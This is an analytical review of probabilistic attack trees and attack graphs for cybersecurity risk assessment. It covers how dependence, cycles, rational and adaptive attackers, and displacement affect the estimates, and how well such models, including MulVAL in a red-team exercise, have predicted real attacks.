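Bayesian attack graphs can have thousands of nodes, so nobody fills in the tables by hand. Poolsappasit and colleagues take one probability for each exploit and compute the rest. They multiply the probabilities at an AND node, and at an OR node they use the rule for an attacker who tries everything, called "noisy-OR" in this setting. The tables therefore treat exploits with the same target as independent once the attacker has met their preconditions. Tables filled this way don't represent one exploit making another easier, although the network could.

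The individual probabilities are also doubtful, because they come from CVSS, the severity scoring system. Methods for converting its scores give such different results that an exact treatment of dependence can't make up for them. For a flaw that an attacker can reach over the internet, with low complexity and no login, Poolsappasit and colleagues multiply three components of the score and double the result, which gives a probability of 1.00. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) uses only the complexity component and gets 0.71. Frigault's simpler method divides the whole score by ten, which gives 0.94 for one such flaw in the thesis. For comparison, the novices in Holm and Sommestad's experiment succeeded in 0.7% of their attempts.

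### Cycles

A Bayesian network can't contain a cycle, because no event can be its own predecessor. But attack graphs often contain cycles, since an attacker may be able to move in either direction between a web server and a workstation.

Suppose an attacker can break into the server directly with probability 0.3 and into the workstation directly with probability 0.2, and can move from either one to the other with probability 0.5. The attacker can reach the server either directly or through the workstation, so the probability of reaching it is 1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.37. Applying the usual rule to both machines repeatedly until the values settle gives the server a probability of 0.43, which is too high because it counts an attacker's return to the server as another chance to reach it. Deleting the connection from the workstation to the server removes the cycle, but lowers the server's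 probability to 0.3.

Wang, Islam and colleagues sorted cycles by how many ways an attacker can enter them in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* (2008). If there is no way in, the analyst can ignore the cycle. If there is one, the analyst can delete the connection that leads back to the entry point. If there are two or more, as in the example, deleting any connection removes a route the attacker could actually take. They therefore count each attacker only on first reaching a state. To calculate a state's probability, they remove all connections leading out of it, along with anything the attacker can then no longer reach. They still assume that exploits are independent.

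Poolsappasit and colleagues disregard cycles because an attacker gains nothing by returning to a state. But this doesn't tell the analyst which connection in a cycle to delete when an attacker might use any of them to reach a state for the first time. *Bayesian Attack Model for Dynamic Risk Assessment* (2016) keeps every path by unrolling the cycles, and criticizes earlier papers for not explaining how they removed cycles.

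Matthews and colleagues leave the graph as it is and stop the calculation whenever it returns to a node it has already used. This makes the calculation faster but introduces some error. On acyclic graphs of up to 26 nodes, their results differed from the exact ones by 0.011 on average. The exact method they tried took about as long on 24 nodes as theirs did on 11,500. The speed matters because their three realistic test networks, with 10 to 15 machines each, produced graphs of 1,053 to 2,341 nodes. The error on graphs of that size is unknown because there were no exact results to compare with.

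Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, describe better exact methods and report that they save time and memory on synthetic graphs. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) still found that exact methods did not scale well, and proposed an approximate method whose running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes. These experiments test whether a program solves the model correctly, not whether the model predicts attacks.

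### Common causes

Two steps can be dependent even if neither affects the other. Suppose half of all companies run their networks badly and half run them well. An attack has three steps, and each succeeds with probability 0.9 against a badly run network and 0.1 against a well-run one. Within each group, the steps are independent. Across all companies, each step succeeds half the time.

| | Assuming independence | Correct |
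|---|---|---|
| All three stages succeed | 0.125 | 0.365 |
| At least one stage succeeds | 0.875 | 0.635 |

The correct figures are averages over the two groups. All three stages succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 against a badly run network and 0.1³ = 0.001 against a well-run one, and the average is 0.365. By symmetry, the probability that all three fail is also 0.365, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.635.

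The chain rule gives the same answer if the analyst uses the right conditional probabilities. Success at the first stage raises the probability that the network is badly run from 0.5 to 0.9. The second stage then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the third, after two successes, with probability 0.89. The product 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 is again 0.365. An expert who is asked about the third stage "given the first two" should therefore consider what the first two successes imply about how well the company runs its network.

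When steps tend to succeed or fail together, an AND node is more likely to succeed than it would be if the steps were independent, and an OR node is less likely to. With two steps, these changes are equal in size. For two of the stages above, the AND node's probability rises from 0.25 to 0.41 and the OR node's falls from 0.75 to 0.59. If success at one step makes success at another less likely, for example because it raises an alarm, the AND node's probability falls and the OR node's rises.

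Over a long kill chain, a common cause can make the assumption of independence badly wrong. With seven stages like these, assuming independence gives a probability of 0.008 for the attacker's success, while the correct probability is 0.24, about thirty times higher. Layers of defence that look independent offer much less protection than that assumption implies if the same overworked team maintains all of them.

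Most trees contain both kinds of node, so the effects partly offset each other. Suppose an attacker tries everything in the original database-theft tree, which has no shared step. If every leaf value is 60% higher at badly run companies and 60% lower at well-run ones, with the averages unchanged, the chance of theft rises from 0.132 to 0.228, because the increase at the top AND node outweighs the small decrease at the OR nodes.

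Attacker skill and poor network management can each affect several steps of an attack. An analyst can represent either one in a Bayesian network as an extra event with arrows to all the steps it affects.

A common cause is easy to mistake for a causal effect because both can produce the same statistics. Suppose records show that attackers who succeed at phishing also tend to find unprotected passwords. Stopping the phishing protects the passwords if attackers find them in the stolen mail, but not if careless companies tend to have both problems.

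The 0.365 also doesn't apply to any actual company. For a single client, finding out whether its network is badly run is far more useful than refining the estimate for any one stage.

### Who supplies the numbers

The argument against modelling dependence is that it requires many more estimates. An event with k direct predecessors needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so one with five predecessors needs 32. Describing every possible dependence among seven steps takes 2⁷ − 1 = 127 numbers, compared with seven under independence. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer say they filled in their twelve numbers "on an intuitive basis" and leave estimation to others. The specialists at Baltic Cyber Shield often disagreed about a single step, so they would be unlikely to agree on 127 numbers.

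Some kinds of dependence can be modeled with few or no extra estimates. A shared step needs none, so there is no good reason to model it incorrectly in a tree of moderate size. A single kill chain needs only one probability per stage, as long as each is conditional on success at all earlier stages. A common cause with two states, such as "badly run" and "well run", takes 15 numbers for seven steps, with two for each step and one for the cause. Because assuming independence can cause large errors, these estimates are usually worth making even if they are rough.

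Full conditional tables are harder to justify. A model built on twelve guesses isn't obviously better than one built on six, and it may look more trustworthy than it is. The tables make most sense for a few pairs of steps where one step strongly affects the other and somebody knows how. For example, antivirus software can't run unless it has been installed. For the rest, an analyst can use the upper and lower limits on the probability that hold however the steps depend on one another.

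## Attackers who choose, weigh costs and adapt

Conditional probabilities can describe how one step of an attack affects another, but analysts usually hold them fixed when comparing defences. This does little harm in a fault tree, because strengthening one relay doesn't make the others more likely to fail. But an attacker who finds one route harder may take another, so a new defence can change the probabilities the analyst used to choose it.

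### The intelligent-adversary objection

The best-known dispute about this concerned biological weapons. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed a bioterrorism risk assessment in which experts assigned a probability to each choice terrorists might make, as engineers do for each part that might fail. The National Research Council (2008), in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, criticised mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data, and the way the assessment represented terrorist behaviour. DHS (2008) wrote a rebuttal to a draft of that review, quoting the draft's central claim that the likelihood of each terrorist decision should be "an output of analysis, not an input".

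In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) criticised a formula that officials used to decide which infrastructure to protect. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the harm it does. In an attack tree, vulnerability is the value at the root.

Cox objects that the three factors may be correlated, which can reverse the formula's rankings. For example, suppose two companies are each attacked in half of all months. The first always has a vulnerability of 0.6. The second's vulnerability alternates between 0.9 and 0.1, and the attacker strikes only in months when it is 0.9. Multiplying the averages gives 0.30 for the first company and 0.25 for the second, but the second suffers a successful attack in 45% of months.

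The product would be correct if the analyst used 0.9 for the second company, but the analyst would need to know how the attacker picks the month. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) makes the same point about an attacker who can wait. If the chance of success is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 each day, an attacker who strikes on the first day succeeds half the time, while one who waits for a chance of at least 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time, after waiting about ten days on average.

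If attackers pick the option that looks best to them, their choice depends on what they know, which may include the state of the defences and facts the defender has missed. The probability that they choose each option can therefore change whenever the defender acts or the attacker learns something. An analyst who holds these probabilities fixed while comparing defences may recommend the wrong defence.

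Brown and Cox give an example with two possible attacks, A and B, which would succeed with probabilities 0.3 and 0.6. If successful, either would kill a million people. The defender can cut the toll of one attack to 100,000, or the toll of both to 200,000. An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so the defender should protect only against B, which leaves 60,000 expected deaths, whereas protecting against both leaves 120,000. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and turns to A if it wouldn't, protecting only against B leaves 180,000 expected deaths and protecting against both leaves 144,000.

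They also say that the defender's risk is lowest if the attacker can investigate both attacks, because there is then a 28% chance that neither would work, in which case the attacker does nothing. This is a mistake, because the attacks that the investigation prevents would have failed anyway. An attacker who can investigate both has a 72% chance of success, compared with 60% for one who can investigate neither.

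### Probabilities for someone else's choice

One reply is that a probability can express the defender's uncertainty about an attacker's choice. Someone can give a chess player a 60% chance of moving the queen while knowing that the player chooses each move deliberately. DHS says that its intelligence analysts considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated probabilities. It also objects that the committee's own models assume terrorists know which choices will do the most harm, when even the US government can't always predict this. Attackers' choices depend on what they expect to happen.

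This reply seems right but incomplete. Brown and Cox's own solution uses probabilities for the attacker's choices, since a defender who knows that the attacker will investigate B should expect B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. The objection therefore only rules out using the same probabilities for every defence. An expert may correctly judge that most attackers will phish a company with its present defences, but have no idea how many will do so once the company has trained its staff.

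In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer that analysts can't take account of what terrorists know if the terrorists know more than the analysts do. They recommend listing the probabilities compatible with the defender's knowledge and choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. In their example, that defence is to protect both targets, which leaves at most 144,000 expected deaths whatever the attacker can investigate, while concentrating on B could leave 342,000.

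Adversarial risk analysis, which Rios and Rios Insua apply to terrorism in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, is a less cautious approach. The analyst models the opponent's decision and assigns probabilities to whatever remains uncertain about it. The National Academies' *The Path Forward* still recommends that DHS treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence, while recognizing how complex each of them is for terrorism. A function need not be a simple product, so this recommendation is compatible with most of Cox's objections.

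### Attackers who want a profit

Buldas and colleagues brought the attacker's choice into attack trees in 2006. As Lenin (2015), in *Reliable and Efficient Determination of the Likelihood of Rational Attacks*, explains, their attacker attacks only if it pays, and then picks the attack that pays best. The tree has one gain, which is what reaching the root is worth to the attacker. Each basic step has a cost, a success probability p and two expected penalties, one for success and one for failure. An expected penalty is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the punishment. The attacker's expected profit, or "outcome", is

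```
outcome = p × gain − cost
          − p × (expected penalty after success)
          − (1 − p) × (expected penalty after failure)
```

An attacker has two routes to a goal worth 20, with no penalties. The first succeeds with probability 0.3 and costs 10, so its outcome is 0.3 × 20 − 10 = −4. The second succeeds with probability 0.2 and costs 1, for an outcome of 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 3. The attacker takes the second route although it is less likely to work. If failing on that route carried an expected penalty of 5, its outcome would drop to 3 − 0.8 × 5 = −1, and the attacker would not attack this target because both outcomes would be negative.

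The attacker's choice depends on the gain as well as the costs. If the goal were worth more than 90, the first route would have the better outcome. The attacker would also switch to the first route if a new tool, such as an AI system, cut its cost from 10 to 2. Its outcome would then be 4, and the attacker's chance of success would rise from 0.2 to 0.3, although neither route had become more likely to work.

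For a whole tree, Buldas and colleagues work upwards from the leaves. At an AND node they multiply the probabilities and add the costs. At an OR node they keep only the branch with the highest outcome. Jürgenson and Willemson (2008), in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, point out three flaws:

- The method credits the attacker with the whole gain at every subgoal, because it is hard to say what a foothold alone is worth.
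- The attacker can't try a second branch as a backup.
- Two trees with the same meaning can have different outcomes.

Their example of the last flaw compares "A, or both B and C" with "A or B, and also A or C". Step A is enough in both trees, but the method gives outcomes of 8,000 and 6,100. In the second tree the attacker pays for A twice and has to succeed at it twice, which is the familiar error with shared steps. (The paper gives A a success probability of 0.1, but the results fit 0.9, so this is probably a misprint.)

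### Backups, order and retries

Jürgenson and Willemson fix these flaws by examining every set of steps that could reach the root. They calculate each set's outcome by multiplying the probability of reaching the root by the gain and subtracting the expected expenses of all the steps, then take the set with the highest outcome. In their example, the attacker needs step C and either A or B. Each step works with probability 0.8 and costs 1,100, including expected penalties, and the gain is 10,000. Steps A and C alone have an outcome of 0.64 × 10,000 − 2,200 = 4,200. Adding B as a backup is worth the expense because it raises the chance of success to 0.768 and the outcome to 0.768 × 10,000 − 3,300 = 4,380.

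The number of possible sets doubles with each extra step, and the exact method is practical only up to about 30 leaves, according to Lenin. It also assumes that the attacker tries all the chosen steps at once, which wastes money when the success of one step makes another unnecessary.

Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, let the attacker put the steps in order and skip any that can no longer affect the result. Applied to the same example, this saves a lot:

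| What the attacker does | Chance of success | Expected expenses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C at once | 0.64 | 2,200 | 4,200 |
| A, B and C at once | 0.768 | 3,300 | 4,380 |
| A, then B, then C, skipping pointless steps | 0.768 | 2,376 | 5,304 |
| C, then A, then B, skipping pointless steps | 0.768 | 2,156 | 5,524 |

Starting with C is best because nothing else is worth trying if C fails. Jürgenson and Willemson prove that taking steps in order never has a lower outcome than trying the same steps at once, and has a higher one if every step costs something. The order doesn't change the chance of success, but it can determine whether anyone attacks. With a gain of 3,000, every simultaneous attack in the example loses money, while starting with C has an outcome of 148. An analyst using the simultaneous model would wrongly conclude that this attacker will stay away.

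A fully adaptive attacker doesn't even settle the order beforehand, but looks at each result and then decides what to try next or whether to give up. In the version that Lenin describes, a step works with probability p, fails with probability q, and otherwise gets the attacker caught, which ends the attack. The value of any situation to the attacker is the larger of 0, for giving up, and the best of the following amounts over all the steps not yet tried:

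```
− cost + p × (value if the step works) + q × (value if it fails)
− (1 − p − q) × penalty
```

The analyst works backwards from the end, where the value is the gain if the attacker has reached the root and 0 if the attacker no longer can. But with 30 steps, each untried, successful or failed, there are up to 3³⁰ situations, or about 200 trillion.

Buldas and colleagues therefore calculated an upper bound on the attacker's profit. An AND node is worth at most as much as its least valuable branch, and an OR node at most the sum of its branches, as long as those branches share no steps. If the bound at the root is 0, no strategy makes a profit. In the example above, step C alone isn't worth trying for a gain below 1,100/0.8 = 1,375, so the bound proves that the target is unprofitable up to that gain. The true limit is about 2,807, so for gains in between, the bound is positive even though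 no strategy makes a profit.

Giving the attacker unlimited retries leads to a better bound. A step that works with probability 0.8 and costs 1,100 per try will always work eventually, at an average cost of 1,375. Average costs then replace the probabilities, and the analyst can look for the cheapest attack, as Schneier did. Here that attack costs 2,750, with 1,375 for C and 1,375 for A or B. If the gain is below 2,750, the attack can't be profitable even with unlimited retries, so it can't be profitable with only one try at each step either. Lenin observes that realistic limits on attackers made the models harder to solve, and that allowing unlimited retries, though quite unrealistic, made them easier.

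Lenin prefers upper bounds because an exact calculation with small errors can show a company to be safe when it isn't. But a bound protects only against errors in the method. If the stolen data is worth twice what the defender thinks, the bound may still be too low.

Defenders rarely know the attacker's gain, and attackers who want fame or revenge may not have one that can be expressed in money. To allow for rough estimates, Jürgenson and Willemson's *Processing Multi-Parameter Attacktrees with Estimated Parameter Values* lets experts give ranges, which it treats as normal distributions. But its rule for multiplying two uncertain values loses most of the uncertainty. For example, if the success probability is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the gain is independent of it and is 100 with a standard deviation of 50, their product has a standard deviation of about 27, but the rule gives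 5.

### Displacement

A defence can make attackers switch to another method or target, which security specialists call displacement. In the database-theft tree, phishing gives a foothold with probability 0.3 and a vulnerable server with probability 0.2. If staff training cuts phishing's chance of success to 0.1, an attacker who always takes the likeliest route switches to the server, so the chance of a foothold falls only to 0.2. Cutting phishing's chance further would not lower this attacker's chance any more. An attacker who tries both routes has no reason to switch, and their chance falls from 0.44 to 0.28.

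Displacement can also change which defence is best. Suppose the money for the training could instead lower the attacker's chance of success on both routes to 0.15. An analyst who assumes that the next attacker will phish, because every past one did, will prefer the training (0.1 against 0.15). But if the attacker can switch routes, spreading the money is better (0.15 against 0.2). To account for this, Cox proposes a two-level model in an abstract quoted by SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence with the best result.

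If the attacker cares about profit, a defence can make a successful attack more likely. Take the two routes with costs of 10 and 1 again, but with a gain of 60. The cheap route has an outcome of 11 and the expensive one has an outcome of 8, so the attacker takes the cheap one and succeeds with probability 0.2. If the defender halves that probability, the cheap route's outcome drops to 5. The attacker then switches to the expensive route, which lowers the attacker's outcome from 11 to 8 but raises the probability of success from 0.2 to 0.3.

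Brown and Cox show how past success rates can hide this danger. They invent records of two kinds of attack by elite and ordinary attackers:

| | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B as with A. B looks harder in the last row only because mostly ordinary attackers use it. A defender who has only that row will defend against A, and if better defences there drive the elite attackers to B, their success rate could rise from 50% to 91%.

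This assumes the success rates stay the same after the switch, which is doubtful. The 91% comes from eleven attacks, and if attackers wait for good opportunities, as Brown and Cox argue elsewhere in the article, those eleven may have been unusually easy. The example still shows that a success rate measured under one set of defences can be a poor guide to what will happen under another.

### Defences and budgets in the tree

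An attack–defence tree extends an attack tree with the defender's measures and the attacker's possible responses to them. The virus example of Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer has this form. Suppose phishing works with probability 0.3 without a filter, a filter would stop it with probability 0.6, and the attacker can disable the filter with probability 0.5. If these events are independent, phishing succeeds with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.21.

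Drawing the responses to each defence helps analysts remember that attackers adapt. But the diagram doesn't show whether the attacker will disable the filter or turn to the server instead. To predict that, the analyst again needs to know the attacker's costs and aims, or has to assume the response that is worst for the defender.

Cost-damage analysis needs less information about motives. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* examines how much damage an attacker could do with a given budget. Subgoals have their own damage values, because an attack that never reaches the root can still be expensive for the victim. In one example, an attacker wants to stop production at a factory. A cyberattack costs 1 and does $200,000 of damage. Breaking in and destroying a robot costs 5 and does $310,000 of damage, including $10,000 for the broken door.

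The analyst keeps only the attacks that no other attack beats on both cost and damage, a set called the Pareto front:

| Attack | Cost to the attacker | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 1 | $200,000 |
| Cyberattack and breaking the door | 3 | $210,000 |
| Breaking in and destroying the robot | 5 | $310,000 |

This version assumes that every step works. If steps can fail, the analyst uses expected damage instead. Finding the most damaging attack for a given budget is NP-complete even in the simplest case, but the paper's methods took less than 0.1 seconds on some trees that had taken hours to analyse by checking every attack.

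A defender who doesn't know the attacker's budget can still use the table, because it covers every budget. Raising the cost of the cyberattack from 1 to 4, for example, would prevent serious damage by anyone with a budget below 4, but wouldn't change the worst that an attacker with a budget of 5 could do. The method gives the worst case rather than a forecast of what an attacker will do. A thief who wants to sell the factory's designs, for instance, may have no interest in stopping production.

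## How well the models have predicted real attacks

Analysts who choose a defence because a model favours it are relying on a prediction, which can sometimes be checked against real attacks. A model can predict attacks well in three senses. It *ranks* well if the systems it rates as easier to attack are compromised more often. It *predicts the path* if attackers take the steps it predicted. It is *calibrated* if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the attacks it gives a 20% chance of success do succeed.

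A model can do well at calibration, ranking or predicting the attack path and still fail at the other two. Suppose ten companies each face one attack, and two of the attacks succeed. A model that gave every company a probability of 0.2 would be calibrated but would not rank the companies. A model that gave 0.02 to the two victims and 0.01 to the other eight would rank them perfectly, but its probabilities would add up to only 0.12 expected successes. A third model might correctly predict that both intrusions would start with a supplier's stolen password, without giving any probabilities.

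Each kind of prediction also needs a different check. To score a ranking, an analyst can pair each victim with each company that withstood attack (16 pairs here) and count how often the model rated the victim higher. A path prediction is only worth checking if the list of paths is short, because a list of every conceivable path will always include the one the attacker took. Checking calibration usually takes far more data than the other two checks, since successful attacks on any one company are rare. If a model gives each company a 1% risk per year when the true risk is practically zero, it takes about 299 company-years of data before the forecast starts to look wrong. Even if the 1% were right, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no successful attack in that much data.

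### Verendel's survey and later ones

Few of the models published by 2008 had passed any such check. In *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis*, Verendel (2009) reviewed much of the work published since 1981 and classified it by what it tried to quantify, what it assumed and how its authors had validated it. Verendel found that researchers had borrowed techniques from computer science, economics and reliability theory, but that the validity of most methods was "strikingly unclear". The title's hypothesis is that numbers can correctly represent security. Verendel called it weak because it lacked support from data, not because anybody had refuted it.

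*Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objected that the hypothesis that numbers can correctly represent security is too broad. Numbers may not correctly represent "health" either, the post argued, but many aspects of health are worth measuring, and many useful things aren't correct. This objection seems fair, and it is a good reason to assess the models' ranking, paths and calibration separately.

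Later surveys of attack trees give little sign that testing against real attacks has become more common. In 2013, Kordy and colleagues compared more than 30 kinds of attack and defence diagram on 13 criteria. The criteria included whether each kind had a software tool, whether outsiders had used it, and whether its case studies were realistic or toy examples, but not whether anyone had compared its results with real attacks. A realistic case study shows only that somebody managed to draw the diagram for a real system. Wideł and colleagues, who covered work from 2014 to 2018, compared methods for giving trees a precise meaning, generating them and calculating with them. These methods make the calculations more trustworthy, but they don't address the main doubt, which is whether the results match real attacks.

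### How long attackers take

In the earliest experiments, researchers observed attackers to develop a model rather than test one. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes an experiment in which researchers invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and continuously recorded what they did. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, used data from such experiments to divide an attacker's work into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers seldom succeed, and then mostly by luck. In the standard phase, they apply known methods and succeed much more often. In the innovative phase, they must invent new ones, and successes become rare again.

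During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as in Arnold and colleagues' model, so the time an attacker had already spent did not change how much longer the next breach was likely to take. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that engineers might be able to model attackers with traditional reliability methods.

The researchers derived the hypothesis from the same data that supported it, so the result shows a good fit rather than a successful prediction. If the hypothesis held more widely, analysts could use it in calibration to choose the shape of their distributions. It would not help them judge which of two systems is weaker or which path an attacker will take.

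A much larger dataset supports the opposite conclusion. Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, analysed intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The exponential distribution fitted worse than two longer-tailed distributions, the log-normal for the time between intrusions and the Pareto for the time to the first one. The time between intrusions also tended to shorten as a computer suffered more of them.

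Both findings could be right, because a mixture of exponential distributions isn't exponential. Suppose half of all computers last 10 days on average before the first intrusion and the other half last 1,000 days. A randomly chosen computer then has a 32% chance of an intrusion in its first 10 days. If it is still clean after 100 days, it almost certainly belongs to the safer half, and its chance of an intrusion in the next 10 days is only 1%. Holm's computers may well have differed in this way, while the students were all attacking the same system. The mixture would also explain why repeat intrusions came faster, since most computers with several intrusions would come from the riskier half. However, intruders who leave a way back in would produce the same pattern.

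Holm's study tests an assumption that many models share, but not a model's forecasts for particular computers. It also leaves out undetected intrusions, which probably include many of the careful, targeted ones that attack trees are supposed to describe.

### Monitoring a live network

*Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, 1999) reports a trial in France of a whole model on a large working system, which was followed for nearly two years. The model's privilege graph resembles an attack graph. Each node is a set of privileges, such as those of one user, and each arrow is a method by which someone with one set can obtain another. *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, by Deswarte and Kaâniche, presents results for 13 months from June 1995, when the Unix network had about 700 users and 300 machines. The tools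 searched for 13 types of vulnerability and assigned each type to one of four levels of difficulty, each ten times as hard as the one below.

From this graph the researchers calculated how hard it would be for an insider to gain full control of the system, using four measures:

- the number of paths from the insider to the goal;
- the effort needed on the easiest path;
- the mean effort for an attacker who remembers untried options and can go back to them;
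- the mean effort for an attacker who considers only the options that the latest step has opened.

The same change can have very different effects on the effort of the easiest path, the number of paths and the mean effort to reach the goal. Suppose there is one path to the goal, with a mean effort of 10, and a careless user opens a second that is just as easy. The easiest path still takes 10, but if the effort is exponentially distributed and the attacker works on both paths at once, the mean effort to succeed on either falls to 5. If the second path is instead a thousand times harder than the first, the number of paths still doubles, but the mean effort falls only to 9.99.

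The results on the live network were similar. The easiest path did not reflect important events, and the number of paths changed so often that it would have caused many false alarms. The mean effort for the forgetful attacker reflected important events well. The other mean was easier to interpret but sometimes too complex to compute.

However, the "events" were changes in the network's configuration and users, and the study did not compare predictions with attacks. It showed that a measure can respond sensibly to changes, which is useful for monitoring but doesn't meet any of the three standards. Deswarte and Kaâniche write "We need real data!", ask whether the model is valid in the real world, and concede that they set the difficulty weights arbitrarily.

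Some researchers proposed collecting the data with honeypots, machines set up to attract attackers and record them. But they did not expect to obtain plausible attack rates or distributions of effort, which a calibrated model would need. Honeypots can show what attackers do after breaking in, so they are better suited to testing predicted paths.

### Comparing models with experts

When there are no real attacks to compare a model with, researchers can test it against expert judgement. *The Cyber Security Modeling Language* (Sommestad, Ekstedt and Holm, 2013) describes a program that calculates the probability that attacks on an organisation's systems will succeed. The user draws the systems and their defences, and the program bases its calculations on a compilation of earlier research on attacks and countermeasures. The researchers had already validated parts of the theory behind the program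 separately. To validate the whole, they used a kind of Turing test, in which experts judged assessments by the program and by people without knowing which were which. The experts judged the program's assessments to be about as reasonable and correct as a security professional's.

*Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* reports the same sort of test for this language's successor, using a generic model of a real industrial control system.

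When judges rate a program as highly as a security professional, this shows only that its answers sound like an expert's. Such a program may still be useful to an organisation that can't afford a professional. But experts can be wrong. At Baltic Cyber Shield, their estimates for single attack steps were fairly inaccurate, and some of the research behind the language also consists of expert estimates. If experts share a mistaken belief, for example about how much a common defence helps, the program will reproduce it and the judges will still approve of the answers.

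People commonly validate risk indicators by asking the organisation's own stakeholders whether the indicators make sense. In *Towards Validating Risk Indicators Based on Measurement Theory*, Moralı and Wieringa call this practice subjective and prone to error, and warn that bad indicators can lead owners to spend their security budget inefficiently.

### An attack-graph tool against two red teams

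The best direct test, Sommestad and Sandström's *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (2015), compared a model's output with what attackers managed to do. Sommestad and Sandström found no earlier test of an attack-graph tool's accuracy under realistic conditions. The closest study had run a tool on seven servers at different times and found that its results changed when the servers did, which shows that the tool is consistent but not that it is accurate.

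The researchers chose MulVAL, a widely cited program that draws attack graphs from a description of a network and a list of its vulnerabilities. A commercial vulnerability scanner supplied the list. The test networks had 199 machines, built from 88 templates and divided among eight fictitious organisations. Scripts imitated the users, following the recorded habits of 17 real office workers but opening every attachment and clicking every link.

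For 48 hours in November 2012, two teams of Swedish security specialists tried to find secret keys hidden in the networks, using only publicly available tools and known exploits. They logged 134 attempts to break in and gained full control of 40 machines. MulVAL had sorted all 199 machines into those where an outside attacker could gain full control and those where it was impossible:

| MulVAL's prediction | Full control gained | Not gained | Share gained |
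|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 29% |

MulVAL ranked the machines less accurately than a coin toss would. If every compromised machine is paired with every machine that was not compromised, there are 3,026 pairs in which MulVAL rated only one of the two as vulnerable. It rated the compromised machine as the vulnerable one in only 510 of those pairs (17%).

MulVAL's path predictions were no better. It produced 495,360 attack paths, far too many for anyone to read, and none exactly matched an attack the teams had carried out. MulVAL gave no probabilities in this test, so its calibration could not be measured.

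#### Why the tool failed

The prediction errors were partly due to the scanner. All 34 "impossible" targets that the teams took over had a vulnerability that the scanner had not reported. The teams used a single old Windows flaw to take over 24 of the 40 machines they compromised.

But when Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL still predicted full control of only 13 of the 40. The rest of the problem came from MulVAL's assumption that an exploit run from another machine gives the attacker only an ordinary user's rights, but the exploits the teams used gave full control at once. MulVAL therefore counted a machine with such a flaw as safe unless the attacker could find a second step. It may have done worse than chance because it discounted the flaws that made a machine easy to take.

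After the researchers corrected both the list and the rule, MulVAL predicted all 40, but they had added the flaws they already knew the attackers had used, which makes the result less impressive. MulVAL also predicted all 40 when any access to a machine counted as success, but it then rated the vast majority of the other machines as vulnerable too, which gives a manager no help in deciding what to fix.

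#### How much the test proves

Sommestad and Sandström answer several objections, including that they tested the scanner and not the attack graph. They partly accept this, but reply that advocates recommend attack graphs because a scanner can supply the input automatically. Earlier research had found that scanners detect only about half of a network's vulnerabilities, so users should expect input of roughly this quality.

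Another objection is that "possible" was never meant to imply "likely". If so, the predictions for the 74 machines that the teams failed to compromise weren't wrong, because the teams might have succeeded with more time or luck. In many cases they had found no attack worth trying, and they rarely tried a reliable exploit from MulVAL's list. This objection applies to the first row of the table but not the second, where attackers gained control of 34 machines that the tool had ruled out.

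The networks were also unusually vulnerable, and some machines had gone without updates for a decade. Sommestad and Sandström think this should have made prediction easier for the tool, because the flaws were old and well known.

The small number of independent observations is a more important limit. Machines built from the same template share flaws, and a team can reuse an exploit once it works. The table could look quite different if the scanner had reported one particular Windows flaw, or if the teams had not thought of it. The test therefore shows that one mature tool, given the input its designers recommend, can fail badly without the user being able to notice, but not that attack graphs generally rank machines backwards.

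### Rankings and tools

A test at another exercise gave slightly better results. *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) examined 18 ways of combining severity scores into one number for a whole system. It compared each with the time attackers needed in 34 successful attacks during an international exercise with more than 100 participants.

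None of the 18 measures accurately represented the time to compromise, but those that used more of the scoring data correlated better with it. Measures based only on a system's most severe vulnerability looked less promising than those that considered all its vulnerabilities. This is consistent with how the probabilities of alternative routes combine, since many weak routes together can make a system easier to attack than its most likely route alone would. Because the sample contains only successful attacks, it can show which of the compromised systems fell fastest but not which systems would have resisted attack.

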